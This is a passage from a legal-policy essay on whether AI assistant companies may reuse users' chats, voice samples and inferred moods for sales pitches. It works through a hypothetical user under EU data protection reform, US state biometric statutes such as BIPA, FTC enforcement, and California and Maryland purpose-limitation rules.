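The word "operate" matters most for persuasion, because the assistant makes its pitch to Marta while it is running, after training. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a critique by the Brussels think tank CERRE, objected that the Commission's clause did not define "operation". Read broadly, the term covers every sentence an assistant writes, including the subscription pitch. Even then, the clause would mainly help the company pass the first step, which it could probably do anyway. The company would still have to show that it needed the note about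 Marta's debts and that its interest outweighed hers.

CERRE also criticised the clause for omitting the interests of third parties. The omission helps Marta, because the mattress maker could not invoke the clause to protect its interest in selling mattresses. The AI company could still cite its own advertising revenue.

### Objections and safeguards

noyb, Max Schrems's campaign group, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using personal data for AI, including chats from decades ago and data about people who were never their customers. This overstates the legal change if the balancing test remains. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concluded that the Commission's similar clause "clarifies, but it does not transform". Companies can already claim legitimate interests for AI.

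ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by a European federation of teachers' unions, makes a more cautious version of the objection. It warns that recognising a broad interest in AI could create a presumption that such processing is valuable to society, which would favour the processing before anyone considers a particular case. A regulator weighing Marta's interests might then give the company too much credit for using AI to write the sales pitch, though using software instead of a call centre gives it no greater need to exploit her worries.

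The Council added references to the right to object in Article 21 and to Article 24, which requires companies to take measures to comply with the GDPR. noyb replies that both already apply. Cornelißen reads the Council's text as guaranteeing safeguards and the right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. If that is correct, Marta could object to processing based on contract, which Article 21 does not currently allow. noyb's criticism is fair if the text only repeats the existing right. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, which would have been simpler. The difference matters less for the subscription pitch, since people can already object unconditionally to direct marketing.

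Health data would keep stronger protection. The Council would allow special-category data to remain in AI systems only where companies had collected them incidentally. Its May draft specified that this exception did not cover sensitive data people provide in prompts to an assistant. Under that wording, the company could not treat Marta's message about her sleep as incidentally collected training data.

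Several governments opposed the AI clause during the negotiations. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to putting a rule for one technology into a law meant to apply to all technologies. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. That position covered more than AI, and Germany, for one, had wanted to loosen data protection further.

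The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

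Some of the people who would have to apply the change are also unconvinced. In a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without consent, and 20% supported it (reported in Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

### A new ground for an old purpose limit

The AI clause concerns the legal ground and would leave purpose limitation in place. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Council's summary, which describes "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data". A recital in the Commission's proposal required companies to meet "all other requirements and principles" of the GDPR. The EDPB treats the legal ground and purpose limitation as separate duties in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context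 of generative AI* (2026), which require a company that collects web data for AI to comply with purpose limitation and meet the three conditions for legitimate interests.

To use Marta's old chats in a sales pitch, the company would therefore still have to pass the compatibility test or get her consent. noyb's warning about chats from decades ago would come true only if regulators accepted a recognised legal ground in place of a compatible purpose. A company could encourage that mistake by describing its purpose as "operating our AI", which, like "personalisation", describes a means without stating the aim.

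Another part of the proposed package does affect the compatibility test, because further processing for scientific research would count as compatible without an assessment under Article 6(4). Under the Council's May draft, research can serve commercial ends, so a company might try to claim that testing which pitches keep customers is research. The draft provides some protection against this. Research should follow ethical standards, protect participants from harm and add to general knowledge, and a company's own description does not decide whether its work qualifies. A company that tested sales pitches on its subscribers and kept the results to itself would have trouble meeting those conditions.

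## Voice samples and biometric privacy law

Marta gave the company a voice sample so that her smart speaker could distinguish her from the rest of her household. The recording contains much more information than is needed to recognize her. A stranger might guess her age, where she grew up and whether she had slept, and software can make some of the same guesses. Several American states have laws on biometrics, measurements of the body or voice that can identify someone. In Illinois, people can sue for a fixed sum when a company breaks the rules.

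### What a company can make from a recording

To make a voiceprint, the application measures features of the speech, such as pitch and rhythm, and a model condenses them into a list of numbers. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists. When someone speaks in the kitchen, the application computes a new list and compares it with Marta's. If the two are close enough, it fetches her notes. The application has to measure a voice to check whether it is Marta's, so it also measures the voices of her guests, who never agreed to this.

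The company could use the same recording to estimate Marta's mood or traits. A model trained on labelled speech might classify her as tired, tense or over sixty. It could do this for a stranger, since the classification doesn't require identifying the speaker. And if Marta is logged in, the company can save a note to her account that she sounded anxious about money, without needing a voiceprint to identify her.

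The sample could also shape how the assistant sounds. Recent cloning systems can imitate a voice from a short sample without further training on that person. Marta would probably find a full copy of her voice unsettling, but the assistant could imitate only her accent or pace. The method used affects which laws apply. Many cloning systems first turn the sample into a list of numbers much like a voiceprint, while software can match her pace just by counting syllables per second.

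### Evidence on similar voices

A company might want its assistant to sound like the customer because people tend to like others who resemble them. Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee tested a version of this idea in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* (2001). On a book-selling website, participants heard reviews read by an obviously synthetic voice tuned to seem extroverted or introverted. They rated the voice and the reviews more favourably when the voice's apparent personality matched their own. The researchers did not imitate anyone's voice, though.

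*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) cites an experiment that comes closer, in which people liked a robot more when its synthetic voice resembled theirs, whether or not they noticed the resemblance. This effect would be troubling if it carried over to sales, because Marta cannot discount an influence she doesn't notice. But people who like a robot won't necessarily buy what it recommends. In the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, tailoring changed people's choices without making the assistant any more likeable.

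Other studies varied the voice without matching it to the listener. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024), voices with a positive or neutral tone were more persuasive in online shopping than negative ones, and middle-aged male and younger female voices were also more persuasive. *Building Trust Through Voice* (2024) found that people trusted assistants more when their voices were attractive to them. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested female synthetic voices in Mandarin on 36 people and found that some voices changed people's choices considerably, depending on the voice and the task. A company could use such results to pick a persuasive voice without collecting anyone's voice sample, so limits on Marta's data would not prevent it.

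Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant sells more when it imitates its listener's voice. The large experiments used text, and their results may not transfer to speech. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) attributed the AI's advantage to its ability to supply large amounts of information quickly. An assistant that talks at an ordinary speaking pace would lose some of that advantage, whatever it gained from a pleasant voice. The case for restricting voice matching therefore depends on what Marta agreed to, and on the plausible but unproven risk that matching makes the assistant more persuasive.

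### The Illinois statute

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) lists voiceprints among its "biometric identifiers", along with fingerprints and scans of the retina or face. Under Section 15(b), before a company obtains a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing it, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use it. The company must also receive a written release, which can be an electronic signature.

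Section 15(a) requires the company to publish a policy on retention and deletion. The company must permanently destroy a voiceprint once it has satisfied the initial purpose for collecting it, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. So if Marta lived in Chicago and switched off voice recognition, the company could not keep her voiceprint for other possible uses.

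However, BIPA has no compatibility test and no clause that deals directly with new uses within the same company. Suppose the company gave its purpose in the written notice as "to recognise who is speaking" and later used the voiceprint to choose sales pitches. Marta's lawyer would argue that she never received notice of that purpose, so her release did not cover it. The company would answer that section 15(b) applies when it obtains a voiceprint, and that it obtained hers properly. The statute's wording helps Marta, because the notice must cover the purpose of using the voiceprint as well as collecting it. But most of the litigation concerns companies accused of failing to give adequate notice, so it doesn't settle the point.

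Section 15(c) forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a voiceprint, even with the person's consent. Read broadly, it would ban any business use that earns money, including use in a paid assistant that recognises its owner. A narrower reading, limited to dealings in the voiceprint itself, seems more likely to be what the legislature meant, and it would not stop a company from using a voiceprint in its own sales pitches. Section 15(d) generally requires consent before the company discloses a voiceprint to anyone else. The Act does not apply to financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, so it may not cover a bank's own voice assistant.

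A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are greater. She does not have to prove that the voiceprint was misused. Potential damages became much larger after the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that each scan was a separate violation. In August 2024, the legislature reversed that result by limiting a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from her by the same method. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that on 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to pending cases. The court reasoned that the amendment changed the damages and not the standard of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

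### Texas, Washington and Colorado

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but it does not require a written release or a statement of the purpose. Only the state can sue. It obtained $1.4 billion from Meta under this law in 2024, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), which was filed in a lawsuit over Meta's voice models.

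Under changes to Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company can no longer infer consent merely because someone's voice is on the internet, unless that person put it there. But the changes exempt processing and storing voiceprints to develop, train or offer AI systems, unless a system is used to identify a particular individual. If Marta lived in Texas, the kitchen speaker's recognition feature would still need her consent, because it identifies her. A feature that made the assistant sound like her would probably be exempt, even if it computed a voiceprint.

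The Texas exemption includes, in effect, a narrow purpose limit. If a company captures a voiceprint to train AI and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the rules on possession and destruction apply, along with the penalties. The clause doesn't mention the requirement to inform people and obtain their consent, so it is unclear whether the company would then have to do so.

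Washington's 2017 law contains the closest equivalent to the European rule on incompatible uses. A company that enrols a voiceprint for a commercial purpose needs new consent before using it in a way "materially inconsistent" with the original terms (Washington State Legislature, 2023). Using a voiceprint enrolled for recognition to help sell products would seem to require new consent.

Two definitions may remove most of this clause's effect. The Washington State Legislature lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers but excludes audio recordings and any data generated from them. Software normally computes a voiceprint from recorded audio, so the exclusion could cover voiceprints too. The law also defines a commercial purpose narrowly, as furthering the sale or disclosure of an identifier to a third party for marketing unrelated goods or services. A company that used Marta's voiceprint only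 in-house might never have such a purpose.

Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act* describes the definition of biometric data in the state's later My Health My Data Act as generally broader than the earlier law's. StateScoop reports that the definition includes voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template, so a recording can count as biometric data before anyone makes a voiceprint from it. Under the Act, a company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond what is necessary to provide the service a person requested.

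Colorado's rules took effect on 1 July 2025 and mention voiceprints, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Unveils New Privacy Rules*. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2025) define biometric data as biometric identifiers that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. The wider term, "biometric identifier", carries its own duties, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Expands Reach of Obligations for Processing Biometric Identifiers and Biometric Data*, so a company may owe people a notice even if it isn't identifying anyone. The notice must explain in plain language the purpose, the retention period and any disclosure, according to National Law Review's summary. The company also needs consent before it sells or shares an identifier, as Byte Back's *New Colorado Privacy Act Rules Adopted* (2024) notes.

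Colorado explicitly requires employers to get consent again if they use an employee's biometric identifier for a purpose that the original notice did not specify, Benesch explains. Customers like Marta can rely on the state's general privacy law, which requires consent for purposes that are neither reasonably necessary to the stated ones nor compatible with them.

| State | Rule on new uses by the same company | When the voiceprint must go | Who can sue |
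|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | None as such, but the notice must state a specific purpose | When the initial purpose is met, or three years after last contact if sooner | The person affected |
| Texas | Only for voiceprints captured to train AI | Within a year after the purpose expires | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington (2017 law) | New consent for materially inconsistent uses | When no longer reasonably necessary for the service, with exceptions such as fraud | Attorney general |
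| Colorado | Consent for incompatible uses | When the initial purpose is met, or two years after last contact if sooner | Attorney general and district attorneys |

### Siri and Alexa

None of this helps Marta unless the company has made a voiceprint. BIPA does not define the word, so courts have had to decide how much analysis turns an ordinary recording into one.

The case most like hers concerns Amazon's Alexa Voice ID, which recognises members of a household so that Alexa can personalise its answers. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon created voiceprints without the written notice and consent that BIPA requires, which Amazon denies. Amazon argued early in the case that people had consented while setting up the feature. The judge called the question a "close call" but let the claim proceed, according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users’ BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*. The judge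 also declined to dismiss a claim that Amazon had profited from sharing the data, but described the allegations as thin.

In November 2025 the court certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014, allowing them to sue as a group. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, reports that in March 2026 an appeals court refused to review that decision. By early October the case had not settled, and the parties had scheduled a second mediation for the end of the month. The Federal Trade Commission's case over Alexa recordings was separate.

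The case against Apple reaches further because it doesn't depend on a speaker-recognition feature. According to *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026), Siri's speech recognition computes "feature vectors" from everything every user says, and these could identify the speaker. Apple argued that people use Siri in different ways and that some features are optional. In January 2026, the judge certified a class, reasoning that the basic process is the same for everyone. Apple estimated that Siri had 2.6 to 3.9 million users in Illinois, so even at one payment of $1,000 each, damages could total $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion.

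Certification does not mean that Apple or Amazon broke the law. But if the Siri plaintiffs win, an assistant whose software produces numbers that can identify a speaker could need a written release just to understand speech.

### Capability without use

Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, sued Meta over the voice messages and other audio functions she had used on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) doesn't cover mere recordings and that it had never used hers to identify her. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* describes how Judge Susan Illston rejected the argument. The relevant question was whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data, and Delgado had produced enough evidence that it could for the case to continue. She did not need to have enrolled a voice sample.

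Illston made the decision in May 2026 and unsealed it in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). She drew on *Zellmer v. Meta*. An earlier order in Delgado's case by the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains that the federal appeals court in *Zellmer* held that "face signatures" fell outside BIPA because they could not identify anyone.

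Meta sought an immediate appeal, arguing that a recording should not count as biometric just because a company could convert it into something else, if the company never did (MLex, *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case*, 2026). Illston refused in July, saying that *Zellmer* had already supplied the standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026).

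Meta has a point, because almost any company with enough recordings and a modern speech model could make voiceprints. If that ability were enough, every stored voicemail might be biometric. The evidence against Meta also included links between recordings and user accounts, and an account can reveal who is speaking without any analysis of the voice. A better test would be whether the data the company has computed could identify a speaker by voice. Siri's feature vectors might meet that test, but an unprocessed recording would not. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

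General terms of service may be enough under other laws. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed another voiceprint suit against Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to the use of his personal data when he opened his account (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). A separate BIPA case continues (Kimery 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). BIPA requires a specific written purpose, which makes the consent defence much harder to use in Illinois.

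### Ordering systems and meeting recorders

Restaurants have argued that their systems recognise words rather than people. In a drive-through case, McDonald's' *Memorandum of Law* (2023) described its software as designed to understand what customers said without identifying who said it. The parties agreed to dismiss the suit soon after McDonald's asked for summary judgment, according to *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023) by Jones Day, the law firm that defended the company. No judge ruled on the distinction. It makes sense as long as the software discards what is particular to the speaker, and the evidence about Siri suggests that whether it does depends on its design.

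Domino's customers made a similar complaint in 2024 about an AI telephone system supplied by ConverseNow (Bloomberg Law, *Domino’s AI Phone-Order System Collected Voice Prints, Suit Says*, 2024). ConverseNow has also faced claims under California's wiretapping law, which do not require a voiceprint. Judge Illston allowed those claims to proceed in August 2025 (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). She asked whether ConverseNow was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its product. Loring and Ramsden caution in *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (2026) that companies have defeated some claims based on capability at later stages, when plaintiffs had to produce evidence.

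Meeting recorders raise a subtler problem because they tell speakers apart without necessarily knowing their names. This process, called diarization, produces a transcript that attributes remarks to "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Five Illinois residents sued Microsoft in February 2026, alleging that Teams does this by analysing pitch, tone and timbre (UC Today). Microsoft replied that its "routine transcription functions" do not personally identify anyone (Adlin, 2026, *Microsoft Says Teams Info Not 'Voiceprint' Under BIPA*). Telling speakers apart during a meeting is different from recognising them at a later one. Microsoft's argument is therefore fairly strong if Teams discards the measurements after each meeting, but it would be weaker if Teams kept them and matched them against later meetings.

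People in a meeting may not have chosen the AI software that records them. *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (Epstein Becker Green) describes a complaint alleging that Fireflies.AI stores voiceprints of everyone present, including people without accounts. A suit filed in 2026 makes similar allegations about Zoom's AI Companion (Richards 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*). Marta's guests likewise did not choose the kitchen speaker that measures their voices to check whether Marta is speaking.

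Lawyers have also used BIPA to challenge the training of voice models. BLB&G (2026) describes suits accusing Meta, Google and NVIDIA of using voiceprints from public audio to train AI. Texas has largely exempted that kind of training, so the same conduct could lead to billions of dollars in claims in Illinois and none in Texas.

### Reading a mood or borrowing an accent

Because these laws depend on identification, they may miss the uses of a voice most relevant to persuasion. A model that labels Marta's speech "tired" need not produce anything that could distinguish her from other people. Millions of people sound tired, so the label would hardly count as a voiceprint even under the capability test. The same is true of software that matches her speaking pace. The company could use either to sell to her without violating BIPA.

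The gap is smaller if the software produces a list of numbers that identifies the speaker before it assigns a label. The plaintiffs argue that Siri's feature vectors count under the law even though they exist to help it recognise words. Voice cloning is the most likely to be covered, because a good copy depends on capturing what is distinctive about a speaker. But if courts base their decisions on these intermediate steps, a company could redesign its software to avoid them and still read Marta's mood, so the change would not benefit her.

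Wiretapping law is another possible basis for a claim. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a case in which a court held that undisclosed sentiment detection by an outside company, Invoca, during calls was enough to plead eavesdropping. The claim depends on a third party listening in, because courts generally accept that a party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it. When Marta talks to the assistant, the company running it is arguably the other party, so it could detect her mood itself with less legal risk than if it hired another company to do so.

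### European rules on voices and emotions

The GDPR also reserves its strictest biometric rules for identification. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as the result of technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification, and Article 9 protects such data as a special category when it is processed to identify someone uniquely. Marta's voiceprint is in this category, unlike a recording of her asking about the weather, so the company will normally need her explicit consent to use the voiceprint.

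The ICO applied this rule to the UK tax authority, HMRC, in 2019. HMRC had asked callers to its helplines to repeat a phrase so that it could recognise them in future, without properly telling them that they could refuse. The ICO ordered it to delete every voiceprint it held without explicit consent, and HMRC removed about five million. Voiceprints can protect taxpayers from fraud, but that benefit did not make up for the missing consent.

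European law, unlike the American statutes, also regulates voice data outside the special category of biometric data. A recording that yields no voiceprint falls outside BIPA, but under the GDPR the recording and any mood label attached to Marta's account are still personal data, so the usual rules on legal grounds and new purposes apply. Article 9 also protects a label that reveals something about her health, whether or not anyone used her voice to identify her.

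The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require that biometric data can identify anyone. A system that judged from Marta's voice that she was about to cancel could therefore qualify, but one that judged this from her typed messages would not, because text is not biometric.

Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines confirm that a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger or impatience in its customers but not in its staff. The difference reflects employers' power over workers, but a customer who confides in an assistant every day may also deserve more protection than someone who rings a helpline once.

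Outside those settings, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and documentation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those duties. Article 50(3) requires whoever deploys such a system to inform the people exposed to it. If Marta knew that the assistant analyses her emotions, she could at least type instead of speaking.

Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from its definition of emotions. The rules may therefore not cover a system that detects only that Marta is exhausted, although they do cover one that detects happiness or anger in her voice. Yet the company would most want to know whether she was tired if it wanted to recommend a mattress or choose a moment when she was least likely to argue. Tiredness is not among the vulnerabilities that the Act bans companies from exploiting, so only its ban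 on manipulative techniques might apply.

### The sample from Marta's kitchen

Suppose the company asked Marta for the sample "to recognise who is speaking", and she agreed. The speaker later recognises her, fetches the note about her bad nights and recommends the sponsor's mattress. The company could say that it used the voiceprint only for recognition and that the pitch came from the notes, but the pitch worked as intended only because the speaker had distinguished her voice from her sister's. In Europe, her explicit consent to recognition for household convenience would not extend to recognition for sales. Marta could make the same argument in Illinois, but its success would depend on how specific a court expects the written purpose to be.

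If the speaker instead bases the recommendation on signs of tiredness in her voice, it doesn't need the voiceprint, so BIPA probably wouldn't apply to that step. The GDPR would, and the pitch would probably fail the compatibility test, as it does when it draws on her chats. The company would face the same problem if it used the sample to make the assistant imitate her accent when she tried to cancel. Making the assistant easier for her to understand is different. If she asked it to speak more slowly, matching her pace would be part of the help she wanted.

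The laws also differ in what the company may keep if the user leaves. In Illinois, the company would have to destroy her voiceprint once it no longer needed to recognise her. BIPA would let it keep a note that she "sounds anxious in the evenings" for the next time she subscribed, because the note is not a voiceprint. In Europe, she could ask the company to erase the note as well.

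## New uses of old data under US consumer law

The United States has no general federal rule requiring companies to use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress has set such limits only in particular fields. A credit bureau, for example, may supply someone's report only for reasons listed in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and federal health privacy rules restrict what doctors and insurers do with patients' records. If Marta lived in Ohio and told her doctor that she was sleeping badly, the health privacy rules would protect the remark, but they normally wouldn't if she told her assistant.

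For most consumer companies, the main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition mentions purposes, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used them to create a partial purpose limit, mainly by holding companies to what they told people when they collected the data.

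### Old data under new terms

In 2004, the FTC brought its first case against a company for applying a revised privacy policy to data it had already collected. The company, Gateway Learning, sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, Gateway began renting customers' information to marketers in April 2003, including their children's age ranges and gender. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this without telling existing customers, and it kept renting out information collected under the old policy.

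The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking its promise. It separately charged that applying the new policy to old information was unfair, and the unfairness charge matters more for assistants. Howard Beales, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The injury the FTC (2004) alleged included unwanted direct mail, a low threshold compared with months of subscription fees. Gateway settled without admitting a violation, so no court tested the theory. The company gave up the $4,608 it had earned and had to get opt-in consent before sharing the old information.

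Suppose Marta wrote about her debts in March, under a policy that promised to use her chats only to help her, and in April the company added sales as a permitted use. On the FTC's reasoning, the company could not quietly apply the new terms to what she wrote in March. It could apply them to what she wrote in May if it had told her clearly about the change. An assistant that keeps rewriting a single profile of her would mix details from before and after the change, so the company would have to record which conversation each detail came from.

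In February 2024 the FTC extended the warning to AI in a blog post, which said that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive (FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024)). The post objected mainly to companies that announce looser data practices only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024)). Its examples were sharing data with third parties and using it to train AI. The post didn't discuss persuasion, and it isn't legally binding.

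OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026), lists personalising ads as a purpose for people on the Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. Someone who told ChatGPT about her debts in 2025 did so before it carried any ads. OpenAI announced the ads openly, so the change was hardly surreptitious. Whether it was material depends on what the earlier policy promised. If the FTC required opt-in consent for old chats, as it did with Gateway, a setting that is on by default would not be enough.

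A company can also break a promise without changing its policy. Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertising. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty, which was available because it was already under an FTC order. Similarly, if the company said it collected the voice sample from Marta's kitchen to recognise who was speaking, using it to sell to her could be deceptive.

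A company can avoid most of these limits by promising very little. If the policy said from the start that the company would use chats "to personalise your experience and promote our services", the FTC would have no broken promise to cite. It could argue that burying the sales use in a long policy misled people, or that exploiting someone's worries is unfair however openly the company announces it, but either argument would go well beyond Gateway. Marta could not bring the case herself, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5.

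### Alexa, Everalbum and the deletion of models

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over Alexa's voice recordings. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and sometimes kept the written transcripts even then. Amazon said it needed the recordings partly to improve speech recognition, but the FTC said this did not justify keeping them forever. Amazon denied breaking the law. The penalty was under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which lets companies keep a child's information only as long as the purpose for collecting it reasonably requires. For adults, the FTC had to base its case on Amazon's assurances that users could delete their recordings. The settlement also barred Amazon from building or improving its products, including its algorithms, with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

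The FTC had gone further in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum took faces from users' photographs, combined them with public datasets, and trained face recognition software that it sold to other businesses. It had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. It also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the face data it had taken without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

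Similar orders followed. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023, Ring, Amazon's home camera business, had to delete models derived from videos its staff had improperly reviewed, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete systems built from images of shoppers' faces.

This remedy could protect Tomas, the customer with no notes. If the company broke a promise by training its renewal model on Marta's budget conversations, the FTC could demand that it delete the model, even if the model contained no personal data. Under the EDPB's opinion, a European company could keep using such a model. The company would lose little by deleting a small model that only ranks renewal pitches. If it had mixed the conversations into the training of its main language model, it would lose far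 more and would fight harder against deletion. All these orders were settlements, so it is uncertain how a court would respond.

### The FTC since its 2024 warning

The FTC has continued to bring cases about uses of data that consumers did not expect. In January 2026 it finalised an order against General Motors, which had offered drivers a feature for assessing their own driving and passed the data to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices. The order bars GM from giving such data to those agencies for five years. The FTC also tightened its rules on children's data in 2025. Companies now need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties for purposes not integral to the service, and the FTC gave training AI as an example.

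In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. Those are the right questions for Marta's case, though the inquiry focused on children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

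Other signs suggest the FTC will be restrained. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. That case was not about personal data, but an agency with this outlook seems unlikely to test a new theory of unfair persuasion against an AI company that had kept its promises.

### Reasonable expectations in California

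California comes closest to the European approach. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), sets out the rule in section 7002 of its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. A business may use personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it collected the information for, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. The original purpose must itself match what consumers reasonably expect. Any other use requires consent. The regulation judges expectations by:

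- the relationship between the consumer and the business
- the type, nature and amount of information
- its source, and how the business collects it
- how specific, explicit, prominent and clear the business was about its purpose
- how apparent the involvement of other companies is to the consumer

Many of the regulation's examples are relevant to AI assistants. Someone who gives a fingerprint to unlock a phone expects the business to use it only for that, and someone who gives a phone number to verify her identity does not expect marketing. Whether a further purpose is compatible depends on what consumers expected when the data was collected and how strongly the new purpose is linked to those expectations. The link is strong when a business uses the data to repair errors in a service the consumer requested, as with the test database in the Hungarian case. Using files from a cloud storage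 service to develop unrelated face recognition, which is close to what Everalbum did, has a weak link.

Under these factors, Marta would expect the company to use what she said about her debts to help with her budget, not to sell her a subscription. The mattress recommendation is even further from what she would expect, because she cannot see that a sponsor is involved.

The company's one good argument is that both pitches could be on the statute's list of business purposes, which is one factor under section 7002. The list includes advertising and marketing to the consumer, except when the business targets people by their activity across other companies' services. Here the company would be using its own chats and need not tell the mattress maker anything. But the link between help with a budget and either pitch is weak. The company must also use the minimum information necessary, so a reminder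 based on usage counts would be easier to justify. It would probably need consent for both pitches as described, though neither the agency nor a court has decided such a case.

California has begun to enforce the rule. In July 2025 the health information website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of sharing with advertisers the titles of articles people had read, including some that suggested the reader had been diagnosed with a disease. The accusations included a breach of the purpose limit. That case involved disclosure to outsiders, so a company that kept Marta's chats to itself could try to argue that its situation is different.

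Under section 7004, accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does a choice that bundles an expected use with an incompatible one, so a single switch for repayment help and sales pitches would not be valid. Refusing must take no more steps than agreeing, and "Ask me later" cannot replace "No". If a business breaks these rules, the CPPA treats it as never having had consent.

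Other Californian protections do less for Marta. She can tell the company to use her sensitive information only for limited purposes. Sensitive information may include her bad nights, as information about health, but not her debts. It also includes the contents of her email unless the business was the intended recipient, so her connected inbox has protection that her messages to the assistant lack. The state's new right to opt out of some automated decisions won't help her, because it covers decisions about things like loans, housing and jobs, and expressly excludes advertising.

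California's statute also treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, as Loomba and Leong point out. If the application inferred that Marta gives in when she is tired, section 7002 would govern the use of that inference, and she could ask to see it. She may have more trouble getting it deleted, because the right to delete covers information a business has collected from the consumer, and she never told the assistant this. According to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, a 2024 amendment adds that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, so the law might still cover her chats after a model is trained on them.

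### Necessity in Maryland

The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024, which has applied to companies' processing since April 2026, depends less on what people expect. A company may collect personal data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. For sensitive data, which include voiceprints and data used to identify someone's health status, both collection and use must be strictly necessary.

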